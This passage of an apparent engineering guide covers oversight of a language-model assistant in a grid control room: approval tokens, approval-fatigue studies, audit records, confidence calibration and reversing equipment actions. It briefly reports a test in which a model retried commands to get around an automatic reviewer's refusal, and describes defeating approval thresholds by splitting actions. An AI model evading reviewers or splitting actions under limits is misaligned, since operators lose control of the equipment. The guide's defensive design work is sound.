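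Correct numbers can mislead in a similar way. In 11 of 310 routine runs, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs. It once retrieved a forecast of generation instead of demand, and in other runs it simulated the wrong hour. Every number was a real stored result, and the answers gave their source and time, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistakes.

The study didn't test whether an operator would be that attentive, because test software played the operator and approved the proposals. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study this next in a control-room simulation. The actions that needed approval were only simulations and forecasts, so the tests involved no real equipment.

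The researchers assumed that the layer was trustworthy. A utility has to control who can add a tool to the permitted list or change a tool's approval setting. The assistant's account must also have no route to SCADA except through the layer. For commands that affect equipment, the gateway itself should check the token, so that a forgotten connection elsewhere can't bypass the approval.

On a live network, the token would also need to be tied to the state of the network, which can change a good deal in 300 seconds. The Greek system tied it to the inputs of the call but not to this state. If another line trips after the operator approves the 40 MW reduction, the token remains valid even though the 0.35 factor is no longer correct. The enforcement layer should therefore cancel unused tokens whenever a relevant breaker changes position, and compare the line flow with the approved proposal again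 just before sending the command.

### Whether people review what they approve

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it properly, can make an operator approve a wrong proposal even when there is time to catch the error. An operator who has too little trust in automated advice may reject good recommendations and lose minutes during an emergency.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues at PNNL, 2022) describes a way to study both problems. It combines trust questionnaires, heart-rate measurements and scores for the operator's actions while a neural network recommends responses to equipment failures. The pilot had only one participant, so it cannot show how often operators make either mistake.

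Larger studies come from other kinds of work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approved 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

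This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and a trained operator might be more careful with a transmission line. The experiment still gives a utility good reason not to assume that operators review an action just because they have to click to approve it.

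Two other studies found less extreme rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided on actions as they came up approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the agent's task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people with an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55.0% of unsafe requests. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, far more than an operator would normally face, and people who rarely see a bad proposal may be even less ready for one.

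An approval history can't show why people approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. A utility therefore shouldn't treat 300 approvals in a row as evidence that the assistant is ready to act alone.

### Fewer prompts, independent checks and visible consequences

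The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with AI agents and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned off the prompts because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session. The Greek system could cause mild approval fatigue because it requires approval for simulations that move no equipment. A control room that runs such simulations all day might do better to limit their computing load in software and reserve operator approval for commands.

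But the remaining prompts must cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a payment system that asked for approval only above certain amounts. Splitting a large payment into small ones defeated the rule every time, until the researchers added a limit on the total. Likewise, an assistant that may lower a generator's output by 5 MW without approval could lower it by 40 MW in eight steps. The enforcement layer has to add up the changes over a set period and ask for approval when the total passes a limit.

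Rules that users write in advance may not solve the problem either. In a check on the first 94 participants in the study of permission policies, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who decided case by case. Engineers might write better rules for a power network than these ordinary users did, but they would need to test the rules on past cases before an operator relied on them.

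Another response is to have a second system check each action. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic checker blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the checker would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, so human review would have added less than one percentage point. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

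For a power network, conventional software can do the check instead of another language model, by simulating the proposed setting and rejecting it if any line would exceed its limit. The software should get the limits and measurements directly from their source, not from the assistant's prompt. If it and the assistant both used the outdated 215 MW limit for L2, they would make the same mistake, and their agreement would give the operator false confidence. A person still has to judge the proposal, because even a correct simulation doesn't show whether the operator wanted a different plant to change its output.

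Operators can do this better if they see the consequences and not just the command. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each used by 20 volunteers:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
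| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence had a less certain benefit. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the full log or the consequence screen.

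The design is still useful for a control room. In the earlier case of the missing message, the operator typed that G7 had to stay above 280 MW during a pump repair, and the assistant later proposed 270 MW. An approval screen that showed only "Set G7 to 270 MW" would hide the conflict. A better screen would show the operator's restriction beside the new setting, followed by the expected change in L2 from 212 to 198 MW. Software outside the model should supply all three, because the model's prompt no longer contained the operator's message.

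The screen should also say how easily the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for software tools.

### The approval record

In the session log for the overloaded line, step 8 records only that the operator approved and links to the approval entry. That entry has to show what the operator approved and whether they had a reasonable chance to review it. The table shows the entry, with invented details where the earlier example had none.

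| Field | Entry for the overloaded line |
|---|---|
| Exact content displayed | Saved copy of the screen: "Set G7 from 310 to 270 MW. Expected flow on L2: 212 to 198 MW. Normal limit: 200 MW." No warnings |
| Further details available | Study result behind a link. Operator opened it at 14:07:05 |
| Time open | 14:06:35 to 14:07:50, or 75 seconds |
| Other activity while open | Two alarms acknowledged at the same desk |
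| Edits | None |
| Decision and person | Approved by the operator signed in at desk 3 |
| Reason | None required for an approval |
| Token | Tied to this operator, session, tool and setting. Valid until 14:11:35, used once at 14:07:51 |

The log has to include a copy of what was on the screen, including warnings, colours and anything the operator had to scroll down to see. A version rebuilt later from the tool call could be clearer than what the operator saw. The software should create the display and the token from the same stored command, so that the text can't show 270 MW while the token permits 250 MW.

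The time a proposal was open is only a rough measure of how carefully the operator reviewed it. The operator may have spent 70 of the 75 seconds on the telephone, or may have known the network well enough to judge the proposal in ten seconds. A four-second approval of a twenty-step switching plan is still worth investigating. Recording other activity at the desk helps explain the time, and comparing many approvals is more informative than setting one minimum time for every decision.

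If the operator changes the setting to 265 MW, the original token must stop working. The software should check the new value, show its expected effect and issue a new token. The record includes both versions and the name of the person who made the change. Otherwise an investigator might wrongly blame or credit the model for the operator's change.

The audit log should record a rejection in as much detail as an approval, because a rejection may leave no trace in the SCADA log. The operator should be able to choose a short reason, such as "old data", "unsafe", "better option" or "no time to review", and add a separately timestamped explanation after the emergency. If the token expires before the operator responds, the audit log should record "no decision", since the operator may never have seen the proposal.

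The record should also link each rejection to the assistant's next proposal. In an OpenAI test that began after an automatic reviewer had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did not do so in any run. If an operator refuses a 40 MW reduction and the assistant proposes 39 MW a minute later, the screen for the second proposal should show the earlier refusal and its reason.

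When the operator approves a proposal on screen but gives the instruction to the plant by telephone, the log entry needs a link to the voice recording, because the spoken instruction may differ from the proposal. Separate rules on spoken operating instructions also apply.

Even complete records can't show whether approvals were sound. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking decision times, edits and rejections, reviewing a sample of decisions, and testing whether people notice wrong proposals that software will block before they take effect. A control room could run such tests in its training simulator, where a planted error can't distract someone managing the real network. If operators approve most of the planted errors, the utility should redesign the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

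## Showing and recording uncertainty

The approval screen for the overloaded line gave the expected flow on L2 as 198 MW, just under the 200 MW limit. It didn't show how much the actual flow might differ from that figure. Adding "90% confident" would hardly help, because the percentage could refer to the meter readings, the power-flow study or the model's answer, and the operator would respond differently to each.

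Even specialists confuse reliability with confidence. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that a machine-learning program for power systems was 85% reliable, then describes the 85% as a measure of the program's confidence. Reliability is the share of decisions that were correct, while confidence is a prediction of how likely a decision is to be correct, and the two can differ widely.

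### Four sources of doubt

Researchers often classify uncertainty by its nature. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) distinguishes randomness that nobody can remove (aleatoric uncertainty) from gaps in knowledge that someone could in principle fill (epistemic uncertainty). An operator with half an hour to relieve an overloaded line would find it more useful to classify uncertainty by what can be done about it.

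| Source of doubt | Example for L2 | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The 212 MW reading carries a "doubtful" quality flag | Compare it with the meter at the other end of the line or with the state estimate |
| Forecast or network model | Demand rises faster than forecast, or the network model has an old value for one line | Leave a larger margin, keep another generator ready and watch the flow after the change |
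| Calculation | The power-flow study stops without a solution | Discard the number, and re-run the study or choose an action whose effect is already known |
| Language model | The assistant proposes G7 in some runs and another generator in others | Check the proposal against the procedure and a conventional study, or work without the assistant |

A failed calculation differs from the other cases because it produces no estimate to be uncertain about. Power-flow software starts from a guess at the voltages, calculates the mismatch between power in and power out at each point of the network, adjusts the guess and repeats until it converges, meaning that the mismatch falls below a set tolerance. If it never converges, the starting guess may have been poor or the data wrong, but the real network may also have been unable to carry the power. The operator should therefore see "no solution" rather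 than the last number the program reached.

Combining the four into a single score would hide such a failure. If three sources each scored 95% and the failed calculation scored zero, the average would be about 71%, which looks like moderate confidence in the flow even though it was never calculated.

### Confidence in words and percentages

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. The model might write "probably" or "90%". A percentage is better than a word, since two operators can read "probably" quite differently and an engineer can't later check it against results. But a percentage is still generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

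The confidence that small models state can be especially uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. This matters to utilities that run a small model on their own premises, although they can access the model's internal values. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these values contain a fairly accurate signal of whether an answer is right, but that the signal is almost unrelated to the model's stated confidence. Reading the signal directly takes specialist work, and customers of a hosted service usually can't do it at all.

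A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that they reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on the difficulty of the questions. Most models were too cautious on easy science questions and reading passages, but when they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence was 34.2% and they were right 9.6% of the time. Stated confidence may therefore be least accurate in an emergency, when an operator most needs it, because the questions are likely to be hard.

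Those models are now old, and on the age questions the reasoning models among them were already much better calibrated than the others. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

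Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a correct one adds 0.01. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

That comparison is stricter than it looks, because the Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is harder to explain by low accuracy alone, since a calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25. The model was also among the newest Google models in the test, so a utility can't assume that an update has improved calibration and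 should measure it again after each one.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

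semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the assistant answers the overloaded-line question ten times. It proposes lowering G7's output in seven answers, lowering another generator's output in two, and opening a line in one. The entropy is then 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers proposed lowering G7's output and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A score based on the probabilities of the exact wording did so 69% of the time. Grouping answers by meaning can still make a sound answer look doubtful, as happened in one of the paper's examples when "1998" and "1 October 1998" ended up in different groups. In a control room, "lower G7 by 40 MW" and "set G7 to 270 MW" are the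 same proposal only if G7 is at 310 MW. It's safer for software to compare the proposed settings than to judge whether the sentences mean the same thing.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal inconsistent answers, but it doesn't catch an error the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later work suggests it is serious. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its sampled answers agreed. On questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one only 58% of the time.

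The outdated OP-114 limit is an example. With 215 MW in the prompt, all ten answers would probably be "no overload" and the entropy would be zero. Every sample starts from the same prompt, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in it. The samples also need a temperature above zero, because a temperature of zero could by itself make them agree.

A utility might want the assistant to withhold any answer whose entropy exceeds a threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests thresholds set to meet target error rates. With one 8-billion-parameter model on biomedical questions, the error rate stayed well above the strict targets because wrong answers with low entropy passed the filter. Adding a small classifier, trained on the model's internal values to predict whether an answer was correct, improved the results.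 Training the classifier requires questions with known answers, and the study covered only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may fail in other ways.

### A range from past errors

Conformal prediction puts a range around a number, such as a forecast flow, using the errors of earlier forecasts. It works with any forecasting program. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) sets out the basic version, called split conformal prediction:

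1. Collect n past forecasts that engineers didn't use to build the program, and find the size of each error, ignoring whether it was too high or too low.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a, the share of misses that is acceptable.
4. Take the error ranked ceil((n + 1)(1 − a)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. That error is the half-width of the range.

With 99 past errors and a = 0.1, the rank is ceil(100 × 0.9) = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error.

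The rule assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. The new forecast's error, still unknown, is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ordered with the 99 past errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th-smallest past error and the range contains the true value.

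Suppose the utility has 99 earlier forecasts of a line's flow after a change in generation, and the 90th smallest error is 5 MW. The forecast of 198 MW then becomes a range of 193 to 203 MW, and the top of that range is over the limit.

The condition doesn't hold in emergencies. Most of the 99 cases will be routine adjustments with every line in service, but L2 was overloaded because its parallel line had tripped. Power was taking different paths, and the errors could be larger for reasons that the past cases don't reflect. The rule gives every past case equal weight, so the range may be too narrow. This problem wouldn't be visible in a good overall success rate. If 20 of 1,000 forecasts follow a line trip, the ranges could miss the true value in all 20 and still contain it 90% of the time overall, as long as they contain it in 900 of the other 980.

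Emergencies alone provide too few past cases. With six earlier trips, the half-width of a 90% range would be the error ranked ceil(7 × 0.9) = 7, but there are only six errors. A 90% range needs at least nine cases, and a 99% range needs at least 99. With exactly nine cases, the half-width of the 90% range is the largest of the nine errors.

Even normal operation isn't perfectly exchangeable. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) applied the method to the day-ahead demand forecasts of New York's grid operator, where errors persist from one day to the next. The typical error also shifted by about 2.5 percentage points in January 2005, so the study left out the earlier years. Persistence alone may do little harm. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites work showing that the basic method loses only a little accuracy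 on many kinds of linked data. It also cites an adaptive version that adjusts the range as results come in, but this takes a series of results, and the operator relieving L2 has one forecast to act on. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) adds that researchers have nearly always tested such remedies within a single climate or operating regime, so those tests provide little evidence about a sudden move to another.

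The basic version also gives every forecast a range of the same width, as *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) points out. L2 would get ±5 MW both on a calm night and in a storm. The screen should therefore describe the past cases used to calculate the range, for example "99 redispatches, 4 of them after a line trip".

### One forecast, three displays

The operator has the same 40 MW proposal in each row below.

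| Text on the screen | What the operator would probably do |
|---|---|
| "Expected flow 198 MW. Limit 200 MW." | Approve it, because the forecast is under the limit |
| "Expected flow 198 MW. Limit 200 MW. Confidence 90%." | Approve it, perhaps with more trust than the figure deserves |
| "Expected flow 198 MW. Range 193 to 203 MW in 90% of similar cases. Limit 200 MW." | Ask for a larger reduction, or approve 40 MW and check the meter afterwards |

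To bring the top of the range down to the limit, the reduction would have to be:

(212 + 5 − 200) ÷ 0.35 = about 48.6 MW

A 49 MW reduction would put the forecast near 195 MW, with a range of about 190 to 200 MW, but would cut the plant's output by 9 MW more than the original proposal. Checking the meter is reasonable here because L2 can carry up to 230 MW for 30 minutes. If the flow settled at 203 MW by 14:12, the operator would still have more than 20 minutes to make a second reduction. On a line without this short-term allowance, the larger cut would be better.

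The range doesn't give the chance of staying over 200 MW, which is what the operator most wants to know. Engineers can estimate this chance from the same past cases if the log records the direction of each error. If the flow was more than 2 MW above the forecast in 15 of the 99 cases, the screen could add "about a 15% chance of remaining over the limit".

### Whether such displays help people decide

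*Decisions in the Balance* compared 15 visual displays and five text versions of the same uncertain wind forecasts. Participants used the forecasts to decide whether to switch off a circuit to prevent a wildfire, as some utilities do in high winds. Their choices depended mainly on how wide the uncertainty looked and whether any part of it crossed the danger threshold. Professional grid operators took part in one of the paper's four experiments. They had experience of real shutoffs and were more cautious overall, but the same visual cues still influenced them.

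The choice of range is therefore a safety decision. Suppose the 50th smallest of the 99 errors is 1.5 MW. A 50% range for L2 would be 196.5 to 199.5 MW, entirely below the limit, while the 90% range crosses it. An operator who reacts when a range crosses the limit would respond differently to the two ranges, although both come from the same data. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people acted more cautiously with a 95% range than with a 50% one.

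Their own three experiments, with more than 900 members of the public, used a similar shutoff task with cash bonuses. Under the bonus rules, switching off was the better choice once the chance of dangerous wind passed 35%. The researchers then added a label giving the forecasters' confidence. In the first experiment, "low confidence" led more people to switch off when the chance was 25%, and fewer when it was 50% or 75%, so it pushed people towards the wrong choice both below and above the threshold. It is debatable whether the label should have changed their decisions, because nobody had defined what "low confidence" meant for the odds. A control room that displays such a label has the same problem unless its procedures tell operators how to respond to it.

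*Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2021) describes a game for the energy industry in which 105 participants decided how much of an offshore wind farm's output to sell when high winds might shut it down. Forecasts with ranges improved some decisions more than others, and in one case a narrow range led participants to take a risk that turned out badly. Everyone saw the single-number forecast first, so the game couldn't measure how well the ranges worked alone.

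Outside the energy industry, showing people a clear probability of a specific event has helped them make better decisions. In a road-salting experiment described in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people who saw the chance of freezing made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the expected temperature. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores from an AI system improved medical diagnoses. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more of the high-confidence advice but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without improving accuracy.

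People's confidence in their decisions is a poor measure of how well they perform. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing users the uncertainty of a forecast made them less confident in their decisions, but their confidence had no significant relationship with their performance. A utility that tests displays by asking operators whether they like them could easily pick the wrong one.

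People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system if they find out quickly whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never adapted. Participants made 50 judgements within minutes and got feedback after each one. Operators see few emergencies and may wait days to learn whether the advice was sound, so they would probably need to practise this in a simulator.

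None of these experiments showed control-room operators a language model's stated confidence. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, has a £400,000 project on control-room displays called *Future Operator Console*. Part of the project covers missing data and uncertainty, and in 2025 NESO was preparing the project's first experiments in a virtual-reality control room. In the meantime, a utility could run its own comparison in its training simulator, using the measures from the one-person pilot by Wenskovitch and colleagues: the time to a decision, the size of the changes the operator made, and how far equipment remained outside its limits.

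### What to log

The table shows the entry for L2 if the screen had included the range.

| Field | Entry for the overloaded line |
|---|---|
| Estimate | L2 at 198 MW after the change |
| Uncertainty and its source | 193 to 203 MW at 90%, for forecast and network-model error only |
| Method and version | Split conformal prediction, version 2 |
| Past cases | List of the 99 cases with signed errors. Half-width 5 MW, the 90th smallest |
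| Input quality | L2 and G7 readings flagged "good" |
| Calculation | Converged at the normal tolerance |
| Model's own confidence | "90%", as generated, with the wording of the request. Not shown |
| Threshold | Warn if the range crosses 200 MW. Rule set by the operations manager. Warning triggered |
| Exact display | Saved copy of the screen, including the colour and scale of the range |
| Outcome | L2 measured at 198 MW at 14:12 |

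If the assistant estimates uncertainty by answering the same question several times, the log should also record every answer, the sampling temperature and the rule for grouping the answers. It should include answers that a threshold kept off the screen, because without them an engineer can't tell whether the threshold is blocking good or bad advice.

If the operator had lowered G7 by 49 MW instead, a measured flow of 195 MW wouldn't show that the forecast of 198 MW was wrong, because the forecast was for a different action. Engineers would have to recalculate the forecast for the action taken. A rejected proposal has no measured outcome, so reviewers should judge a sample of rejections with a conventional study. If they check only the accepted proposals, the assistant will probably appear more accurate than it is.

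### Checking calibration from the log

Once the log has outcomes, the basic check is simple. Engineers collect the answers that the assistant gave at 90% confidence and count the correct ones. If 72 of 100 were correct:

90% − 72% = 18 percentage points of overconfidence

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 90% and 72%. If the true rate were 90%, the number of correct answers in a sample of 100 would typically differ from 90 by about 3. The size of the gap is less certain, because 72 correct answers out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 63% to 81%. A sample of ten answers would provide almost no information about the gap.

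The 100 answers may also combine situations in which the assistant's accuracy differs. Suppose it was right in 66 of 80 answers about routine alarms (82.5%) but only 6 of 20 answers after a line trip (30%). Telling operators to "read 90% as 72%" would understate its accuracy on routine alarms and, more dangerously, overstate it after a trip. Answers from different model versions need separate counts for the same reason.

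To check every confidence level at once, engineers sort the answers into groups and compare stated confidence with accuracy in each. Suppose another 50 answers came with 60% confidence, and 33 of them (66%) were correct, so the assistant was underconfident by 6 points. Over all 150 answers, the average gap is:

(100 × 18 − 50 × 6) ÷ 150 = 10 points

The underconfident answers have cancelled part of the error. Expected calibration error avoids this by ignoring the sign:

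(100 × 18 + 50 × 6) ÷ 150 = 14 points

ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that this measure depends on how the groups are drawn, so the utility should fix them before looking at the results.

The same log can test the conformal ranges. Of 200 ranges with 90% coverage, about 180 should contain the measured value. If only 150 do, the past cases no longer resemble current ones, and engineers should find out what changed before they widen the ranges. A new line rating affects only the comparison with the limit, but a new power plant or an error in the network model could make every forecast worse.

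## Reversing an action on software and on physical equipment

Staff may want to undo an action that was based on a wrong forecast. If the fault lies in the assistant, they can usually restore an earlier version of its software, but this does not reverse a change already made to a generator's output. Returning the generator to its previous output is a new action, taken on a network that has since changed.

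### Restoring the assistant's software

A utility is most likely to restore an assistant's model, system instructions, document index and settings. Staff keep a copy of each earlier version and switch back to it, often within minutes. A hosted model is the main exception, because the provider may have retired the old version. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to define a known good state for OT that uses AI, so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup.

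Rolling back an assistant should restore a combination of model, instructions and index that engineers have tested together, since instructions written for a new model may work badly with the old one. Restoring can also bring back an old error. Suppose the index update of 15 June adds revision 7 of procedure OP-114, which changes L2's limit from 215 MW to 200 MW, but breaks the search for other procedures. If staff restore the index of 30 May, the search works again, but the assistant goes back to giving the limit as 215 MW.

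### What a database can undo

Databases have the most complete form of undo. A program can group several changes into a transaction, and the database applies either all of them or none. Suppose a program is changing L2's limit in two tables and the second change fails. The database has kept the old value, 215 MW, in its log and writes it back into the first table. Other programs normally can't read the new value until the transaction commits (becomes final), so nobody has acted on it.

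A rollback command can cancel a database update only before the update is committed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a database tool that committed each update before it replied, so a later rollback command had nothing left to cancel. To reverse a committed update, staff have to make a further change or restore a backup, and restoring a backup also removes any correct changes people have made since it was taken.

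Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Lowering generator G7 from 310 to 270 MW meets only the first. The plant's staff or equipment have to return G7 to 310 MW, and generators elsewhere have already raised their output to cover the missing 40 MW.

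### Why equipment is different

If a breaker cuts off a street for an hour, closing it restores power but doesn't undo the hour customers spent without it. The street may also draw more power than it did before the outage, because heaters and refrigerators that usually run at different times all start together. Engineers call this cold load pickup, and it can overload a feeder that supplied the same customers within its limits an hour earlier.

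The network may have changed by the time a line is returned to service. While the line's breaker is open, the alternating voltages on its two sides can drift out of step, and closing the breaker when the difference is large causes a surge that can damage generators. A crew may also have started work on the line, and energising it could kill someone. A saved record that the line was in service at 14:00 doesn't show whether either danger is present.

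In a water system, the product itself leaves the site. Suppose a treatment plant supplies 500 litres a second, and an assistant in execution mode sets the chlorine dose far too high. The operator notices after 20 minutes and restores the correct dose. Water takes 15 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the plant's outlet, so, ignoring mixing, five minutes' worth has already gone into the mains:

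500 litres × 300 seconds = 150,000 litres

Another 450,000 litres are still on the site, where staff may be able to hold or dilute them. Staff can flush the mains and warn customers about the water that has left, but correcting the dose won't help anyone who has already drunk it.

### Compensating actions

Flushing the mains is a compensating action, a new action meant to counter the effect of an earlier one that cannot be erased. The idea comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to stop long transactions from locking records for hours while other programs waited. They split a long transaction into shorter ones, T1 to Tn, which commit separately, and gave each a compensating transaction, C. If the sequence stops after step j, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order:

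T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Their example is an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, a customer books a seat, and then five other people book, bringing the total to 86. To cancel the first customer's booking, the program has to subtract one from the current total and store 85. If it wrote back the old figure of 80, it would lose five valid bookings. A compensating transaction therefore doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state.

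Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that some actions, such as firing a missile, have no compensation, and that others have only a partial one, such as a second letter explaining that the first was a mistake. A compensating transaction can also fail because of an error in its own code, leaving the system unable to finish the sequence or undo it. They suggest having alternative code ready or asking a programmer to fix the problem, and note that other transactions can continue during the repair because the saga holds no locks. A power network keeps running during a repair, so a switching sequence that stops halfway may leave a line close to its limit until someone works out what to do.

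A system can also use forward recovery, which means completing the missing steps instead of reversing the finished ones. This is often the better choice in a control room. Suppose restoration software opens the switches on both sides of a damaged section, then fails before it can supply the customers beyond it from another feeder. Reversing the steps would reconnect the damaged section, while finishing them would restore power to those customers if the other feeder has enough spare capacity.

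### Four classes of control action

A utility can sort control actions by what it would take to reverse them.

| Class | Electricity example | Water example | What reversal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely reversible | A small change to a generator's voltage setting | A small change in pump speed | A command back to the earlier setting |
| Reversible with delay or wear | Switching off a capacitor bank, which has to discharge before it can return to service | Stopping a large pump, whose motor can overheat if it starts too often | Waiting time and a count of operations |
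| Reversible only after new checks | Opening a transmission line | Draining a main, which staff have to refill slowly, flush and test | A new study, inspection or water sample |
| Irreversible | Cutting off customers | Releasing water from a reservoir into a river | Compensation only |

The class depends on the situation as well as the command. Opening one of two parallel lines may not interrupt anyone's supply, but the same command on the only line to a town cuts off its power. The class can also change with time. In the chlorine example, the plant could still contain all the overdosed water for the first 15 minutes, but after that some of it could no longer be recovered.

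Waghmare and Sufi rate AI tools on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible", and treat an unrecognised call as irreversible. They place changes to a physical state in the second most serious level, "hard to recover". This is a sensible default for general software, but a control room needs finer distinctions, because that level would cover changes to both a pump's speed and a transmission line.

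Their results also show that classifying an action takes some care. Many developers provide hints about their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The levels implied by these hints differed from the researchers' draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested, only 75 stayed the same. Neither comparison shows which rating was right, but a utility should have its own engineers check a vendor's label before accepting it for a tool that operates the utility's equipment.

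### Putting back the 40 MW

By 14:40 demand has risen slightly, and L2 carries 199 MW. The parallel line is still out of service. G7's output fell by 40 MW in about four minutes, but suppose the plant can raise it by only 4 MW a minute, so restoring it would take:

40 ÷ 4 = 10 minutes

Each megawatt added at G7 puts 0.35 MW back on L2:

199 MW + (0.35 × 40 MW) = 213 MW

The line would end up 13 MW over its normal limit and 1 MW above the flow that started the incident. It would pass 200 MW within the first minute, because each minute's increase adds 1.4 MW to the flow. The operator could restore only about 2.9 MW at G7 before the line reached its limit. The 30-minute allowance up to 230 MW might also be shorter this time if engineers calculated it for a cooler line.

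The answer changes when the parallel line returns. Suppose L2's flow then drops to 130 MW and the factor to 0.20. Restoring G7 would bring L2 to only 138 MW. The operator therefore needs a new study of the network's state just before the reversal, which should include the case where the parallel line trips again.

### The rollback plan

In execution mode, the enforcement layer should refuse to send a command until the log contains a plan for reversing it. A reversal plan is also useful in advisory mode, because the operator can consider it before approving the command.

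| Item | Entry for the overloaded line |
|---|---|
| Prior state | G7 at 310 MW, L2 at 212 MW, parallel line out. Settings of the generators that will cover the 40 MW |
| Compensating action | Raise G7 by 40 MW and lower the other generators by the same total |
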